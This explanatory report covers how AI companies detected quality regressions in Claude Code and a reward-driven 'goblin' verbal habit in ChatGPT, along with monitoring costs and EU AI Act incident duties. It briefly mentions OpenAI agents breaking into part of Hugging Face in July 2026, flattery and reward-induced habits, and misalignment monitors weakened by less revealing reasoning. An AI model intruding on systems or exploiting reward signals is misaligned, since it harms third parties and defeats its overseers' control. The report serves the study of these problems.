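Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on September 4. Later complaints about Claude Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug, so Anthropic rolled back the change for that model on September 12. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too as a precaution.

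Anthropic learned of all three faults through complaints. In early August, it could not tell these reports from the usual complaints, and it began investigating only late in the month. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody immediately connected the two because the change seemed routine. Anthropic acknowledges that it had no clear way to link reports to recent changes.

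### Three changes to Claude Code

The faults of spring 2026 were in Claude Code and related products rather than in the model or the servers. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In tests, medium effort had been slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks.

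Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7. It had misjudged how much its customers would mind. None of the usual three reasons explains this failure, because the tests had detected the loss. The many users who stayed on medium did not necessarily approve of it, since people often leave a default alone even when they dislike the results.

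The second change introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit stay available to the model. From March 26, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming faster. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools. The deletions also stopped the service from reusing stored results. Anthropic believes this caused a seemingly unrelated complaint, that some customers were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected.

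The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed it on April 10.

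A test for this bug can set the clock forward instead of waiting an hour. It needs to send more than one message after the pause, because the first deletion was intentional and only later deletions show that something is wrong.

For two weeks in late March and early April, the lower effort and the session bug were both present. A user who had both problems would have seen only a partial improvement when the default changed back on April 7.

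The third change came with the release of Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16. The model tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

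The earlier evaluations had not measured the affected ability well enough. Although a drop in one evaluation out of many could be luck, a real effect is more likely here. With 20 independent evaluations and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, chance would flag the same evaluation for both models only about 5% of the time. Anthropic also found that the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, which a test of each line by itself could miss.

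InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit that also found a decline. Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Measuring how an agent works, rather than whether it succeeds, can reveal a change before failures accumulate. However, a change in the tasks could also produce these changes, and Anthropic's report does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims.

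InfoQ also quotes a user who points out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the agent directly, but in an automated process they may not notice it until several tasks later. Another user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The phrases this user quoted differ from the instruction Anthropic published, so they may come from another part of the prompt. After any rollback, it is worth checking which version customers are running.

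Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public, and to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the tool's system prompt. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that could make the model less capable.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the company to include those words. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time. A percentage rise does not show how common a word is, and a single use of "goblin" in a metaphor is harmless.

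Mentions of goblins increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI split them by the personality users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which partly explained the mentions, but they had also spread to responses without that prompt.

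OpenAI suspected that its training was the cause, so it compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". One reward signal, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A signal unaffected by the words would have done so in about half. As with the flattering GPT-4o update, rewarding a style that users seemed to like had also encouraged unintended behaviour.

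To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked it during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by almost the same proportion in both conditions, although the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs became examples for later training, and the model then used the words more readily everywhere.

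After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. But the prompt was not the whole cause, because GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality and mentioned them even more than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its training data contained many examples with these words. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. For later training, the company removed the reward signal and filtered out examples with creature words.

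The habit was common enough to measure, but no evaluation tracked it. OpenAI contrasts it with bugs that show up as a sudden fall in an evaluation score. Comparing how often an old and a new model use every word could catch such habits, but it would also flag many small changes. With 50,000 words and a 5% false-alarm rate, about 2,500 words would seem to have changed by chance. A company would need a much stricter threshold, and people would then have to judge which changes matter. OpenAI's search identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further verbal habits, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

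### Privacy, cost and late detection

The conversation in which a fault occurred is usually the best evidence about it, but companies have good reasons not to let engineers read it. Anthropic's internal rules limit when engineers can see what users have written, particularly in conversations that users have not reported as feedback. In 2025, these rules protected privacy but also kept engineers from examining many of the cases they needed to reproduce the faults.

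Software can check for some faults without anyone reading users' conversations. It can count stray Thai characters by server, or mentions of goblins by personality, and show engineers only the totals. But somebody must first know what to count. To investigate an unfamiliar fault, a company may have to ask affected users for permission to read their conversations, or rely on conversations they have already reported. Specific examples from users helped both Anthropic investigations.

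Cost also limits monitoring. If a service handles 10 million requests a day and grading each one costs a tenth of a cent, grading them all would cost $10,000 a day. Grading a random 1% would cost $100 and still provide 100,000 graded answers, enough to notice the rate of a known failure rising from 1% to 1.1%. But the sample has only a 1% chance of including any particular dangerous action. Sampling therefore works well for tracking the quality of ordinary answers, but it may be worth checking everything done by an agent that can delete data or send money.

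When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". It already had a similar system for use inside the company. OpenAI regards monitoring as an extra layer of protection and relies mainly on training the model to behave well. Monitoring can still miss problems, because GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's.

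Full monitoring also creates more false alarms for people to read. At 10 million requests a day, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms daily. Reading them at one minute each would take 21 reviewers working eight-hour days.

Even a fast and accurate monitor may detect a failure only after it has harmed someone. After the faults in Claude Code, Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits, which compensated them for lost usage but not for the hours they had spent correcting bad code. The software can hold an agent's riskiest actions until the monitor has checked them. This slows the agent and helps only if the monitor detects the danger.

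### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use in hiring. As of December 2026, the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models are in force, but the main requirements for high-risk systems are not.

Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the category for models that could cause large-scale harm, must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models,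 block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The EU's code of practice, which binds only the companies that sign it, suggests monitoring methods such as collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels and keeping logs that protect privacy, according to the English text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies that build their own products on a model must monitor it within those products. They must also give independent evaluators free access to it, unless it is similar to a model already judged safe enough. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI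 Safety* reports that companies must submit a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on its severity. The code is about systemic risks, so it would not normally cover a habit of mentioning goblins or a 3% drop in coding quality.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the AI Office about the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

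Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data actively and systematically throughout a system's lifetime (Springlex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*, 2024). Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). The shop's lamp assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so neither article would apply to it.

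It is unclear whether Articles 72 and 73 already bind anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their main requirements. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement does not mention Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats them as having been in force since August 2, 2026 for systems in regulated products.

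A good argument against this reading is that few providers, if any, would have to follow Articles 72 and 73 today. Under the amended law, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the postponed rules apply is exempt from most of the Act until its design changes significantly after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, but had not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed the July amendments. Guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, is due by September 2, 2027.

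Once Article 73 applies, providers will have up to 15 days to report most serious incidents after becoming aware of them, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires them to investigate without delay, but they must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until they have informed the authorities. Undoing changes one at a time on the live system could break this rule, so investigators should first save the faulty version and its logs, then experiment on a copy.
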